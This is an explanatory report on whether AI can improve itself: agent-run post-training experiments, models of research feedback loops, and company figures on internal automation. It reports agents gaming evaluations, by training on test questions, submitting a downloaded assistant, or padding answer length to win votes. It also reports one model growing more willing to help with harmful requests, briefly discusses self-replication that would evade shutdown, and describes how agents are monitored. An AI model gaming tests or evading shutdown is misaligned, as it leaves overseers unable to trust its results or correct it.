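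In both tests, a program can check whether the goal has been met. Neither test requires working out whether faster training is worth pursuing, or whether the trick the model found will work on a model a thousand times larger.

### Training a whole assistant

A language model that has only been pretrained can continue a piece of text but is bad at answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People normally do this by choosing example conversations, training the model on them, comparing versions and repeating. Agents can now do this work, which is a much larger share of model development than speeding up one program.

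In *ImportAI 449* (2026), Clark described an early test called PostTrainBench. An agent received a small base model, one named benchmark to improve on, and ten hours on a single chip. It could choose its own data and methods, but it was not allowed to train on the test questions, alter the scoring program or swap in another model. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did best. Some agents broke the rules, for example by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished assistant and submitting it.

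*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) gave agents a harder version of the task, without a named benchmark. Ten frontier models each received the same NVIDIA base model, with about 30 billion weights, and were told to make the strongest model they could. Each had six days, 1,000 hours of chip time and $300 to spend on running itself. No human chose the training data or wrote the training code. The organisers then tested the ten resulting models on 20 benchmarks and asked people to compare their answers without knowing which model had written them.

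NVIDIA had made its own assistant from the same base model, which gave the organisers something to measure against. For each benchmark they calculated

$$g = 100 \times \frac{s - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{NVIDIA}} - s_{\text{base}}},$$

where $s$ is the score of the agent's model. If the base model scored 20, NVIDIA's assistant 70 and the agent's model 58, the agent would have closed 76% of the gap. That was in fact the median result, over 12 benchmarks, for the best agent, GPT-6 Astra. The weakest agent closed 32%, and all ten produced a working assistant.

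People also liked the best of these models. Its rating was level with that of NVIDIA's assistant (1,095 points against 1,094) when Huang and colleagues adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, but lower without the adjustment (1,161 against 1,182). NVIDIA's assistant was also not at its strongest, because its step-by-step reasoning was turned off.

The agents used known methods for all this. All ten trained their models on public collections of example conversations, and six then used standard techniques to steer the model towards answers that people prefer. The agents spent much of their time on the same problems that slow human engineers down. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, spent seven hours and 39 test jobs dealing with memory errors before it wrote its own training program, which ran about seven times faster. Another agent's job waited almost 31 hours in a queue. At one point the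 organisers had to limit memory because the agents were reserving so much that chips sat idle.

Using more chip time did not reliably produce a better model. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, when its model had answered 59 of 60 questions on a test that Gemini had written. It had used 19 of its 1,000 hours of chip time, but people preferred its model to those of two agents that had each used about 1,000 hours.

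The organisers then gave each agent three more days and the votes people had cast on its model. Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's assistant in people's ratings, and GPT-6 Astra's model went from closing 76% of the gap on benchmarks to closing 87%. But the median change on benchmarks was only two points. The largest gain in ratings went to a model whose typical answer had grown from 61 tokens to 508, and one agent decided that length was "the only lever" on votes. Another agent's model improved in people's ratings while becoming much more willing to help with harmful requests, which the instructions had not addressed because they didn't mention safety.

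These results are good evidence that agents can carry out post-training from start to finish, but weaker evidence that they can do it reliably, because each agent had only one run on one base model. The agents also mostly fell short of an assistant NVIDIA had already built. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, none of the ten models beat it in the first stage.

Sceptics would find the results from a system called A-Evolve-Training harder to explain away. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that it ran the post-training of another 30-billion-weight model for several weeks with no human in the loop. It came eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching record highs while the outside score stayed flat. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign.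 It could not change the final goal, which people had set, but it did stop relying on a measure that had gone wrong, which is part of what a good researcher does.

### Does the improved system do the next round?

In RSI Arena, the agents improved a smaller model, but their own capabilities did not change. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that closing the loop would require the improved models to carry out the next round of research.

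*RSI-Env* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a small experiment in which a system could retrain its own model and rewrite its own harness, with each accepted version taking over the next round. It started with Qwen3.8-27B, a model with about 27 billion weights, and a very simple harness. When the researchers asked it to improve its knowledge, its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, rose from 82% to 85% and then to 88%. In another run, with no particular target and no benchmark scores to guide it, the system still improved from 65.2% to 73.2% on a test of graduate-level science and from 53.3% to 56.7% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The AIME gain amounts to one more correct answer out of 30.

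| System | What it changed | What people fixed | Did the improved system do the next round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural architecture search | The layout of a network | Task, score and available parts | No |
| AutoML-Zero | A learning program | Tasks, score and basic operations | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs, including some used in AI training | A scoring program for each problem | Indirectly, through slightly cheaper training |
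| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own harness | Coding tests and rules of the search | Yes, with the same underlying model |
| autoresearch | The training program of a small model | Measure and time limit | No |
| RSI Arena | The weights of a separate, smaller model | Base model, budget and final tests | No |
| RSI-Env | Its own weights and harness | Starting model and the rules of each setting | Yes |

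RSI-Env is therefore recursive in the plain sense, but its results also show why recursion alone need not lead to dramatic improvement. Each of the two steps on SimpleQA added three points, so the gains showed no sign of growing, though two steps are far too few to establish a trend. The system also had trouble keeping its gains in one ability while it worked on another.

People do more in these loops than choose a topic. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) examined 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% relied on a target that a machine can check, such as a set of software tests or an exact answer. The procedure for making improvements was almost always a fixed program, so the loop could improve the system but not the procedure itself.

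Removing the outside check doesn't seem to help the system go further. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with nothing to check it against. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% as the models increasingly rephrased themselves. A single check against an outside source in the third round was enough to get them adding new information again.

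### Choosing the questions and building a better successor

Sarma and colleagues found that no disclosed system has reached the top of the ladder. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) gives an idea of how much that would involve. It tests whether models can do the research that builds the next model, which includes work on architecture and training algorithms, and finding and selecting data for pretraining and post-training. An agent could be excellent at one of these tasks and poor at the rest. Choosing which problem to work on is harder to test than any of them.

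Bentley told Live Science that a system can't recursively self-improve unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. The hardware requirement goes too far. Better algorithms have already allowed developers to get much more out of the same chips, so an AI that found better training methods could build a better successor without designing a chip. The testing requirement is more reasonable, because a system that can't tell whether its successor is better or has only learned to score well may spend several rounds improving the wrong thing.

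François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, made a more general objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a mind's body, surroundings and culture as well as on the brain or program itself, and that most of what a clever person achieves comes from tools and knowledge that other people built up over centuries. In his view, civilisation as a whole, rather than any single mind, designs better tools and machines, so an AI with a better "brain" would still be limited by everything around it.

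Chollet's argument works well against I. J. Good's original picture of one brilliant machine redesigning itself, but less well against an AI company, where agents already have the code, the chips, the published research and thousands of colleagues' notes. He also wrote the essay years before language models could program. His point that the surroundings matter still holds, though. In RSI Arena, for example, some of the best models in the world lost hours to storage limits and queues.

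It may never be obvious when AI has fully taken over building its successors. The start of that shift is already unclear because, as John Thickstun has observed, engineers have long used one generation of models to help write the next. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that people may hand over responsibility so gradually that there is never a clear "last" model built by humans.

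### A copy is not a successor

News stories sometimes confuse self-improvement with self-replication, in which a system makes a working copy of itself. A perfect copy has the same weights and abilities as the original, so a model could copy itself a thousand times without producing one that is better at research. A model may also help train a better successor without passing on any of its own weights. In RSI Arena, GPT-6 Astra produced a new assistant that was not a copy of itself and was less capable than it.

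The two abilities also raise different worries. Copying matters mainly because a system that could copy itself without permission would be harder to shut down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2025 that models were rapidly getting better at simplified versions of the tasks involved but still struggled with some of the steps needed in the real world. These controlled tests measured what models can do when asked. They don't show whether a model would try to copy itself unprompted, or whether it could design a better model.

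Copying a model can still support self-improvement by adding to the research workforce. But in that case the company starts the copies, so the model doesn't need to be able to replicate itself.

### How far bounded gains could go

Anthropic accepts that people still choose the goals and that its models are much worse at this than at carrying out experiments. But it argues that AI seldom advances through brilliant ideas. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is already good at much of that work. If people spent nearly all their time choosing directions and AI did the rest, each person could steer far more research than before.

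Small gains can become large when they multiply. Suppose agents find 50 separate ways to shorten a training run, each saving 1% of the time that remains. The run then takes $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, of its original time. None of the 50 needs a new idea about the purpose of AI research, and people could approve every one. The actual saving may be smaller, however. Two fixes may remove the same delay, so that the second saves nothing, and an improvement that works in a small model may not work in a large one. The agents may also use up the easy fixes early.

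The theoretical limits that sceptics cite do not rule out AI building AI. Several results collected in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* suggest that a system cannot keep improving indefinitely by training on its own output. But companies can also give their models outside data, experiments and human advice, and none of those results limits what AI can achieve with them. The survey suggests that this process might look like a growing set of methods that people have checked, used with a model whose own ability rises much more slowly.

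The sceptics are right about what the public systems do, but that doesn't mean progress will stay slow. A company could move much faster with agents that never choose a research question, if enough of their improvements still work in the full-sized model and people can choose questions fast enough to keep up.

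## The case that research speeds up without a runaway, and the arithmetic both sides use

Some researchers expect AI to speed up its own development, perhaps several times over, without the speed-up feeding on itself. They give two main reasons: parts of the research process will stay slow even if AI takes over the rest, and improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. People who expect an intelligence explosion mostly accept both points and use the same equations. The two sides disagree about what numbers to put into those equations, and nobody has good measurements of the most important ones.

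### When only part of the work gets faster

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 50 writing code and 50 waiting for experiments to finish. AI then makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes 5 days, the waiting still takes 50, and the project as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast as before. In general, if AI speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor of $s$, the whole job gets faster by

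$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s},$$

which in this case is $1/(0.5+0.05) \approx 1.8$. Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would go only twice as fast.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It is a standard argument against a runaway, but it also explains how research could speed up suddenly after a slow start.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speed if AI is 1,000 times faster |
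|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times |

If AI is very fast, raising the automated share of research from 90% to 99% speeds up the work far more than raising it from 50% to 90%. A company could automate most of its research with modest results, then speed up enormously when it removes the last few slow steps.

The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before, but researchers can change the mix. If writing code takes almost no time, they can write more of it, such as tools that catch mistakes before an experiment starts, and then need fewer experiments. Kwa's formula for uplift allows for this. When half of a job becomes ten times faster, it gives an overall speedup of $10^{0.5}$, or about 3.2, instead of 1.8. Which formula is more accurate depends on how well one input can substitute for another,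 and computing power is the hardest input to replace.

### Experiments, training runs and chips

AI companies spend most of their research computing power on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to training that did not directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

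Budgets also give a rough idea of how much extra labour would increase research. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its money sensibly, 1% more of any input should increase research by 1% multiplied by that input's share of the budget. An estimate they cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a frontier model. On that figure, doubling the number of researchers and changing nothing else would produce only about 26% more research ($2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$). This reasoning works best for small changes, so it is less reliable for a change as large as a million AI researchers arriving at once.

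Training runs that last months cause a different kind of delay, because a company may produce only a few generations of models a year, however many good ideas it has. In their paper for Forethought, Eth and Davidson suggest two ways to reduce this delay. Developers can improve a finished model with short rounds of further training or better tools around it, and they can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still make it ten times larger in effect. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

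Better chips take longest. Ord gives the example of designing a successor to the technology that prints today's most advanced chips, a cycle he measures in decades. Buying more of the existing chips is quicker, and better models help pay for them by bringing in revenue and investment. The added computing power then produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second feedback loop, and in their equations it could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. But it is slower than the software loop and depends on investors, electricity and local acceptance of data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

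Data could also run short. Some researchers argue that most algorithmic progress has come from better data, while others argue that new methods let models learn more from the same amount of data. Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering of pretraining text to give only a one-time boost. Post-training data may be easier to keep producing, because AI systems could help design the tasks that models practise on.

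Because chips and money take time to arrive, most of the argument is about software alone.

### Why ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues studied how much research it takes to keep an industry improving. They found, as Cunningham and colleagues report, that industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed more and more research effort to maintain a steady pace. With a fixed number of researchers, progress would have kept slowing.

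AI research seems to follow the same pattern. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, according to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, an article on the blog Noahpinion. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

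The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic. In the same article, he compares AI research to the kind of mathematics at which AI went from hopeless to extraordinary in about three years. He thinks both fields have plenty of easy gains for a system that can keep trying indefinitely. He may be right for a while, but Cunningham and colleagues note that the gains may tail off quickly when AI systems optimise algorithms on their own, and researchers have often seen this informally.

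A runaway is still possible even if new ideas get harder to find. Semiconductors are a classic case of diminishing returns, yet Davidson has estimated that every time total research spending on computing hardware doubled, the cost of computing halved five to seven times, though he and Eth think this may be somewhat too high. A runaway depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

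Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, and the one after that takes 18. Two copies need three months to write six papers, and four copies need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two copies finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up despite the ideas getting harder. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

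### The feedback equation

This reasoning can be written as an equation, a version of one from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of growth. Let $S$ be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling $S$ lets the same chips do twice as much research work. Let $E$ be the amount of research effort. Then

$$\text{growth rate of } S \;\propto\; \frac{E^{a}}{S^{b}}.$$

$a$ is the return to effort. If $a$ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. If $a$ is 0.7, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. $b$ is how fast ideas get harder. If $b$ is 1, each doubling of $S$ halves the speed at which the same effort improves it.

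Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research effort then rises in step with the software, so $S$ can take the place of $E$:

$$\text{growth rate of } S \;\propto\; S^{\,a-b}.$$

As the software improves, each doubling takes $2^{\,b-a}$ times as long as the one before, so doublings get quicker if $a$ is larger than $b$ and slower if it is smaller.

If $b = 1$ and $a = 1.2$, each doubling takes $2^{-0.2}$, or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. If $a = 0.7$ instead, each takes $2^{0.3}$, or about 1.23, times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

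| | $a = 0.7$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 7.4 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |
| Fifth doubling | 13.8 months | 6 months | 3.4 months |
| First ten doublings together | 15 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, so whether they take 3 years or 15 matters a great deal. But the second doubling takes between 5 and 7.5 months in all three cases. Because measurements of AI progress are rough, it could take an observer more than a year to tell which case applied.

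In Jones's model, $a$ could not be larger than 1, because extra researchers get in each other's way. It can be larger here, because better software may make AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous, and may let them run more experiments.

Published estimates usually give the ratio $a/b$, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. A ratio above 1 means acceleration, but how quickly the doublings speed up or slow down also depends on the sizes of $a$ and $b$. In Eth and Davidson's example with a ratio of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 23% in the case above, because they in effect set $a$ to 1 and $b$ to about 1.43.

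### Can research labour replace chips?

The cases $a = 1.2$ and $a = 0.7$ could describe the same company under two assumptions about its experiments. Suppose that doubling both its research labour and the number of experiments it runs would make its software improve $2^{1.2}$ times as fast. Labour contributes 0.7 to that exponent and experiments contribute 0.5. (These numbers are invented.) If the number of experiments grows as fast as research labour, $a$ is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If the company lacks the chips to run more experiments, only labour grows, so $a$ is 0.7 and progress slows.

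People who expect an explosion reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of $S$ halves the compute needed for a useful experiment, the same chips can run twice as many, and $a$ goes back up to 1.2. But this works only if researchers can learn from small experiments. If they need experiments nearly as large as the newest model, the compute per experiment does not fall, because the company uses its efficiency gains to make the newest model more powerful rather than smaller. In this example, the company breaks even if the number of useful experiments grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each doubling of $S$.

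Forethought's paper lists several ways for cleverer researchers to save computing power. They could find bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments, stop each one as soon as the result is clear, and compare that result with everything the company has already learned. They could also focus on methods that need few large experiments, such as better prompts, short rounds of further training, and better tools around the model. Finally, they could extrapolate from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

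Some of these savings have a limit. Suppose a company learns nothing from six in ten of its experiments because of mistakes or poor choices. A perfect planner would get two and a half times as much out of the same chips, but it could make that gain only once. Savings raise $a$ only if they keep growing as the models improve, which might happen if researchers could learn the same lesson from smaller and smaller tests.

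Historical data can't settle the matter, because computing power was growing quickly throughout the period they cover. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that researchers may have been finding the easy ideas at each new scale, which they couldn't keep doing with a fixed supply of chips. A study cited by Cunningham and colleagues gives this worry some support. It estimates that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If so, some of the best improvements may have depended on having more chips.

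The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and experiment compute to estimate how well labour can replace compute, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, suggest that companies could give different teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare what they achieve. An easier option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. Until a company does something like this and publishes the results, outsiders can't tell whether $a$ is closer to 0.7 or 1.2.

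### How strong is the loop now?

Eth and Davidson's estimate is the most favourable to a runaway. They started by comparing how quickly the computing needed for a given task had fallen with how quickly the number of researchers had grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI's analysis gave a ratio $a/b$ of 1.4, with a likely range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

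Eth and Davidson then adjusted for two things these figures leave out: language models also improve through better post-training, and they gain abilities that earlier models lacked. Eth and Davidson thought each of these might as much as double the ratio, which brought their estimate to between 1 and 4. Finally, they cut it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for the number of chips no longer growing.

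The falls in computing cost were measured, though mostly in areas other than language models. The number of researchers is a proxy for effort, since it doesn't account for their skill or how many chips they had. The upward adjustments and the final cut are guesses, and they change the answer more than the data do. The final range includes both slowdown and runaway. Eth and Davidson call an explosion "at least decently likely" if nobody intervenes, but say nobody can be confident either way.

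Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) start from today's companies instead of full automation. They ask whether a one-point gain on the ECI, Epoch AI's capability index, brings enough extra research to produce another point. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, so 1% more effort yields about 1% more efficiency. They also find that 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. Gaining a point therefore takes about $1/0.065$, or roughly 15%, more efficiency, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15% to produce the next.

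They compare this with what has happened at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from AI. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point ($4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$), which is below the threshold.

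| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold a year | A 2024 estimate for pretraining; estimates for all stages of training are 3.5-fold and 10-fold |
| Growth in research effort | 3-fold a year | Estimates of staff and chip numbers; how companies divide their spending is a guess |
| Effect of efficiency on ECI | About 15 points for a 10-fold gain | Fitted to many models, assuming that better methods and more chips have the same effect |
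| Effect of one ECI point on research | 9% | Staff's own estimates of their productivity |

The result is sensitive to these choices. If algorithmic efficiency is growing 10-fold a year, the threshold is about 7%, so 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also measures uplift rather than the speed of research. With the exponent of 0.55 that Kwa cites for labour, the 9% falls to about 5%. The evidence therefore leans against a self-sustaining loop at present, but not by a wide margin.

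A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. At 9% per point, each extra point brings about 0.6 of another, which brings 0.36, and so on. The total comes to

$$1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + \dots = 2.5 \text{ points}.$$

If the company kept adding staff and chips at its usual rate, a steady loop of this strength would eventually make progress about 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, and progress would then stay at that speed. This is the simplest version of the middle position. It also fits METR's finding of an acceleration at Anthropic, which METR attributed mostly to AI even though bottlenecks remained.

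The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. In a September 2026 guest post on Noahpinion, he estimated that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

Cunningham and colleagues' method gives a similar answer to Naam's if the uplift is smaller. Technical workers in METR's survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that is 2% to 4% per point, and the loop would need to be about four to seven times stronger. Much of the gap between the two estimates could depend on how much one trusts Anthropic's staff to judge their own productivity.

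The loop also seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that OpenAI finds the agents increasingly useful. But running more agents also counts as more research effort, so this growth doesn't show that each unit of effort now yields more progress.

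### Why a strong loop may still not run away

These estimates leave out the research gains that never reach the next model. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences multiplies the strength of the feedback by the fraction of gains that survives in a working successor, then divides by the rate at which research gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the result is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In the earlier case, where $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1$, a company that loses a fifth of its gains to failed tests and slow reviews would have a ratio of $0.8 \times 1.2 = 0.96$, just too low for its research to keep accelerating.

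In Burtsev's model, a bigger budget makes everything faster but leaves this ratio unchanged. Fast progress is therefore not evidence of a self-sustaining loop, and a loop that has just become self-sustaining may look like ordinary progress for some time. The length of a development cycle also limits the speed of growth, because an improvement can grow by at most this ratio in each cycle, however many researchers a company has. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the most it can grow in a year is by a factor of 2.25.

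But the loop could run through several companies. Suppose that each improvement at one company leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at a rival that copies its methods, and the same is true in reverse. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but each improvement leads to 1.1 more across the two. An estimate based on a single company would miss this. Burtsev's numerical examples use illustrative values, so his model helps identify what to measure, but it can't be used to tell which side of the threshold AI is on.

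An acceleration could also stop partway because AI improves some parts of the work much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Suppose half the cost of training comes from code that agents can easily optimise, and half from a design that they can't improve. If the agents make the first half ten times cheaper, training becomes only 1.8 times cheaper overall, for the same reason as in the 100-day project. Further work on the code then helps very little. Some parts also have a limit on how far they can improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, no improvement can make it more than twice as fast.

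Such gains may be concentrated in work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. AI could then become extremely good at optimising programs without getting much better at the rest of research. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that it could spread if, for example, a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from much less data.

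Ord makes the most general argument against a literal runaway. The equation above treats improvement as continuous, but real improvements arrive in steps, when a company finishes a new model or a better tool. For capabilities to head towards infinity in a limited time, a company would have to complete an unlimited number of steps, so the time per step would have to shrink towards zero. Larger steps wouldn't help, because if each one takes at least a month, the company can complete at most 12 a year, and each adds a finite amount.

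Ord doubts that the time per step could get close to zero. Some steps already take only seconds, such as when an agent rewrites the instructions around a model, but repeatedly improving those instructions alone would soon stop helping. Pretraining takes months. Better methods could shorten it, but Ord expects each kind of step to have some minimum length.

He therefore thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves at a steady percentage rate. As AI takes over the research, each step gets shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the steps can't get any shorter, growth settles at a new steady rate, which could be very high. For example, if each step then took a month and made the software 20% better, the software would improve almost ninefold a year. Finally, progress levels off as the remaining improvements run out.

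This also limits what the estimates of loop strength can show. Ord argues that measurements over a short period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns may be stronger or weaker later. A ratio above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is some evidence against. It also matters how the ratio is changing and how much further the time per step could fall. Ord suggests that governments might require frontier companies to report how long their steps take.

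The absence of a runaway does not reassure him much. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade of ordinary progress. Safety research, companies' deliberations and society's ability to respond might not speed up nearly as much.

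## How much of the work AI already does inside the companies

Estimates of how much AI speeds up its own development depend on how much it already helps researchers, and much of the evidence for that comes from asking them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also publish figures on how much of their work AI does. Every figure in the table comes from the company it describes, and each company decides what to count, so the figures may not be more objective than staff opinions.

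| Company and date | What the figure measures | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Lines of code added to the company's codebase that it can trace to Claude | Over 80% | Counts lines, whatever they are worth |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | AI research and development work that Claude "leads" while a person supervises | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic's own models did the rating |
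| OpenAI, September 2026 | Whether it has an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks under human direction | Yes, according to OpenAI | OpenAI set the goal and judged the result |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Agent running time for each human workday | 3.1 workdays | Counts time, whether or not the agent achieves anything |
| OpenAI, January to July 2026 | Successful tasks of 4 to 8 human hours in which a person had to step in | Over half | Leaves out tasks with an unclear outcome |
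| Google, April 2026 | New code that AI generated | 75% | People and AI now edit the same code |
| Google DeepMind, September 2026 | Code changes that people handed over entirely to an agent | 11.9%, up from 7.5% in April | A change can be one line or thousands |

### Who writes the code

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026 the share was over 80%. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and some of the remaining code came from ordinary programs that generate routine files. The company's leaders have publicly given a higher estimate, 90% or more, which also counts throwaway scripts and experimental code.

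Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code. By October its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was calling that number "meaningless" because AI now deeply influences all the code its engineers touch, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He has a point, because if an engineer drafts a function, an agent rewrites half of it and the engineer then corrects the agent's mistake, there is no obvious way to say who wrote it.

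A high share of AI-written code doesn't have to mean that people write less, either. Suppose an engineer who writes 1,000 lines a week gets an agent that adds another 4,000. AI now writes 80% of the code, but the engineer types as much as before. People may not have typed all of the remaining code, though. Anthropic's typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining fifth would still be 1.6 times what the engineer merged in 2024. It seems unlikely that Anthropic's engineers are typing more than they did then, and one of them said they had written no code for about five months. Much of the remaining fifth is probably code that a program generated or that Claude wrote without the company being able to trace it.

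Engineers also produce more code when AI makes it easier to write. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, since much of the extra code would have little value.

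The extra code doesn't seem to be bad. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by the middle of 2026. Pichai says bugs and other problems now force Google's engineers to undo a third fewer changes. He credits AI, although better testing could have the same effect.

### Who leads the work

Counting lines leaves out everything in research that isn't code. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It rates the company's work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels:

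- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI finds the problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use by itself.

A routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days. The incident seems to fit AL4, because a person noticed the problem and handed it over, but Claude worked out how to solve it. At AL5, Claude would have noticed the crashes and installed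 the fix without being asked.

By August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), and none was at AL5. So for roughly two-thirds of the work, AI was doing large parts of the job under close direction.

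The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may look more sudden than the underlying improvement was, because the scale has sharp steps. For example, if leading a task means doing more than half of it, a better model that raises AI's contribution from 45% to 55% on a quarter of all tasks would raise the share that AI leads from zero to 25%. If the tasks are all the same size, AI's share of the total work would rise by only 2.5 percentage points.

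Anthropic had its own models assign the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. A model might accept an agent's claim to have solved a problem, or overlook an unrecorded conversation in which a person had the important idea. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic could reduce the doubt by asking the people who did the work to rate a random sample of tasks, then publishing how often they agreed with the model.

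It is also unclear how closely people supervise the work that Claude leads. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checks all their actions before they take effect. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person. Engineers also watch their own agents, so people see more than those 50, but they could read only a small fraction of what 30,000 agents do.

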